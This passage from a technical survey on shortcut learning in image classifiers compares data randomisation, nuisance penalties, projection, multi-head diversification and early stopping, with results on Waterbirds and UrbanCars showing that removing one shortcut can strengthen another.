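| Penalise a nuisance | Labels or examples of the nuisance | Loss of target information that overlaps with it |
| Train several solutions | Unlabelled data where shortcut and target come apart, and a few labels | About twice the computation per step |
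| Stop early | A small labelled set where shortcut and target come apart | Testing saved versions and giving up later gains |

**Altering the data** makes the shortcut useless for prediction. Alavi tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with an added watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and shortcuts) from 66.5% to 98.2%.

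These edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits from image-generating software, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%. Across the data sets tested, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type.

Edits that change the target do more harm. When Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong type of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a simulation with a linear model and no noise, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this. The equivalent mistake in self-supervised training is an alteration that changes the target, such as distorting colour when colour is the target.

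**Penalising a known nuisance** changes the loss instead. In the adversarial version, a second network tries to identify the nuisance from the representation, and the encoder minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{nuisance}}$$

where $L_{\text{nuisance}}$ is the second network's loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A constant representation would hide the nuisance perfectly, so something must preserve the rest. For the layer they added to finished encoders, Stojnić and colleagues used a term that keeps each new vector close to the original.

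If the nuisance lies along a known direction $b$ of length 1, one can subtract it from a vector $z$ without further training:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot b)\,b$$

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) applies projection to CLIP on Waterbirds. Projecting out the vector of each picture's own background raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 55.5% but lowered average accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. Using a random landscape photograph instead raised worst-group accuracy to only 42.7%, so most of the gain depended on knowing the exact background. The projection also removes any part of the bird's representation that lies along the background vector, which may explain the lower average.

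**Training several solutions** doesn't require designers to know the shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give one network several output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but their answers on a second, unlabelled data set should be statistically independent. The main part of the loss is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j)$$

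where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled data and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data. A further term discourages heads from giving every unlabelled example the same answer.

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a head that recognises birds and a head that recognises backgrounds both fit the labels perfectly. If all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures, the two heads' predictions share 0 bits of information. Two identical heads would share 1 bit, but so would two heads that always disagree, which is why Lee and colleagues penalise shared information instead of rewarding disagreement.

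To choose a head, someone labels the 16 pictures on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies them most accurately. On a version of Waterbirds with this perfect correlation, the method reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, because both had learned similar rules. On tumour slides from a new hospital, the method was 90.4% accurate, compared with 68.4% for an adversarial penalty in an earlier benchmark.

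The method did less well on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for the shortcut, but only 40.6% without them.

Choosing among heads can work only if the underlying network represents the target. Alavi's experiments suggest how much this matters. Retraining only the last layer on edited pictures gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy for birds, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but 19.0% for cats and dogs, with a network trained from scratch on pictures with the marks. If self-supervised training has already suppressed the target, a better classifier on top won't help.

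**Stopping early** can preserve a target that training later discards. In majority-vote training, Shafayat and colleagues used about 174 labelled problems to stop near peak accuracy. World models may benefit too, since LeWorldModel represented the jumping dinosaur fairly well before losing it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers some theoretical support from a simplified classification task in which a shortcut eventually suppresses the target feature.

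This method is less precise when the labelled set is small. With 174 labels and 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

Stopping training early also fails if the network learns the shortcut first. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a picture dataset in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time in training. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues chose the stopping point using labelled pictures that covered every combination, but accuracy still fell from 97.6% on ordinary pictures to about 28% when neither the background nor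 the object matched the car.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

UrbanCars also shows what can happen when designers remove only one of several shortcuts. Li and colleagues used group DRO, a standard method that gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. They gave it labels for the background but not for the added object. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when a shortcut did not match the car, compared with ordinary pictures.

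| Training | Only background disagrees | Only object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |

When given labels for the background, the method largely fixed the background problem but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object. With labels for the object instead, the drop caused by a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 31.4 points. Li and colleagues found similar effects when they edited the data. Changing textures or backgrounds in ImageNet training images made networks somewhat more dependent on the carton watermark.

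Alavi explains this with a model in which the target and the shortcuts each count for or against the right answer. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5, and the answer is right when the total is positive.

| Picture | With the background's vote | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only object disagrees | $2 + 3 - 2.5 = 2.5$ | $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |
| Both disagree | $2 - 3 - 2.5 = -3.5$ | $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |

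The network gets the first picture wrong without the background's vote, which had been offsetting the object's misleading vote. The worst total still improves, from $-3.5$ to $-0.5$. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Designers only need to remove enough shortcuts for the target to outweigh those that remain.

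In this example, the object's weight stays the same, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that the network relies on the object more than before. But reliance can also increase. In one of Alavi's runs with cats and dogs, the network barely responded to the grating at first, but responded strongly after retraining with the other three marks randomised.

The effect was smaller on the bird photographs. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases. Alavi repeated the experiment with CLIP, both fine-tuning it and training a linear probe on it, and the average changes were in the predicted direction. This replicates the effect with a contrastively pretrained encoder, but Alavi removed the shortcuts during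 later training with labels.

Li and colleagues also tested encoders pretrained without labels. Compared with a network of the same architecture trained with labels, MoCo v3 relied more on watermarks, textures and backgrounds, while a masked autoencoder relied less on watermarks and backgrounds but more on texture by one measure. These comparisons show that self-supervised encoders can rely on several shortcuts at once, but not what happens when one is removed during pretraining. Robinson and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing this, since harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

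By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found in 2026 that reducing encoders' sensitivity to JPEG compression tended to reduce their sensitivity to other traces too, such as those left by resizing or the make of camera. Their tests included CLIP and the self-supervised encoders DINO and DINOv2. They suggest that these encoders pick up a broad class of fine pixel traces, in which case suppressing one trace would weaken the others. A background and a watermark, however, have little in common, so removing one leaves the other intact.

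Designers may therefore be able to treat related traces together, but they need to test unrelated shortcuts in every combination. Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and combines the layers according to which kind of change a picture seems to contain. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. It requires a list of the shortcuts, and the model could still rely on one that isn't listed.
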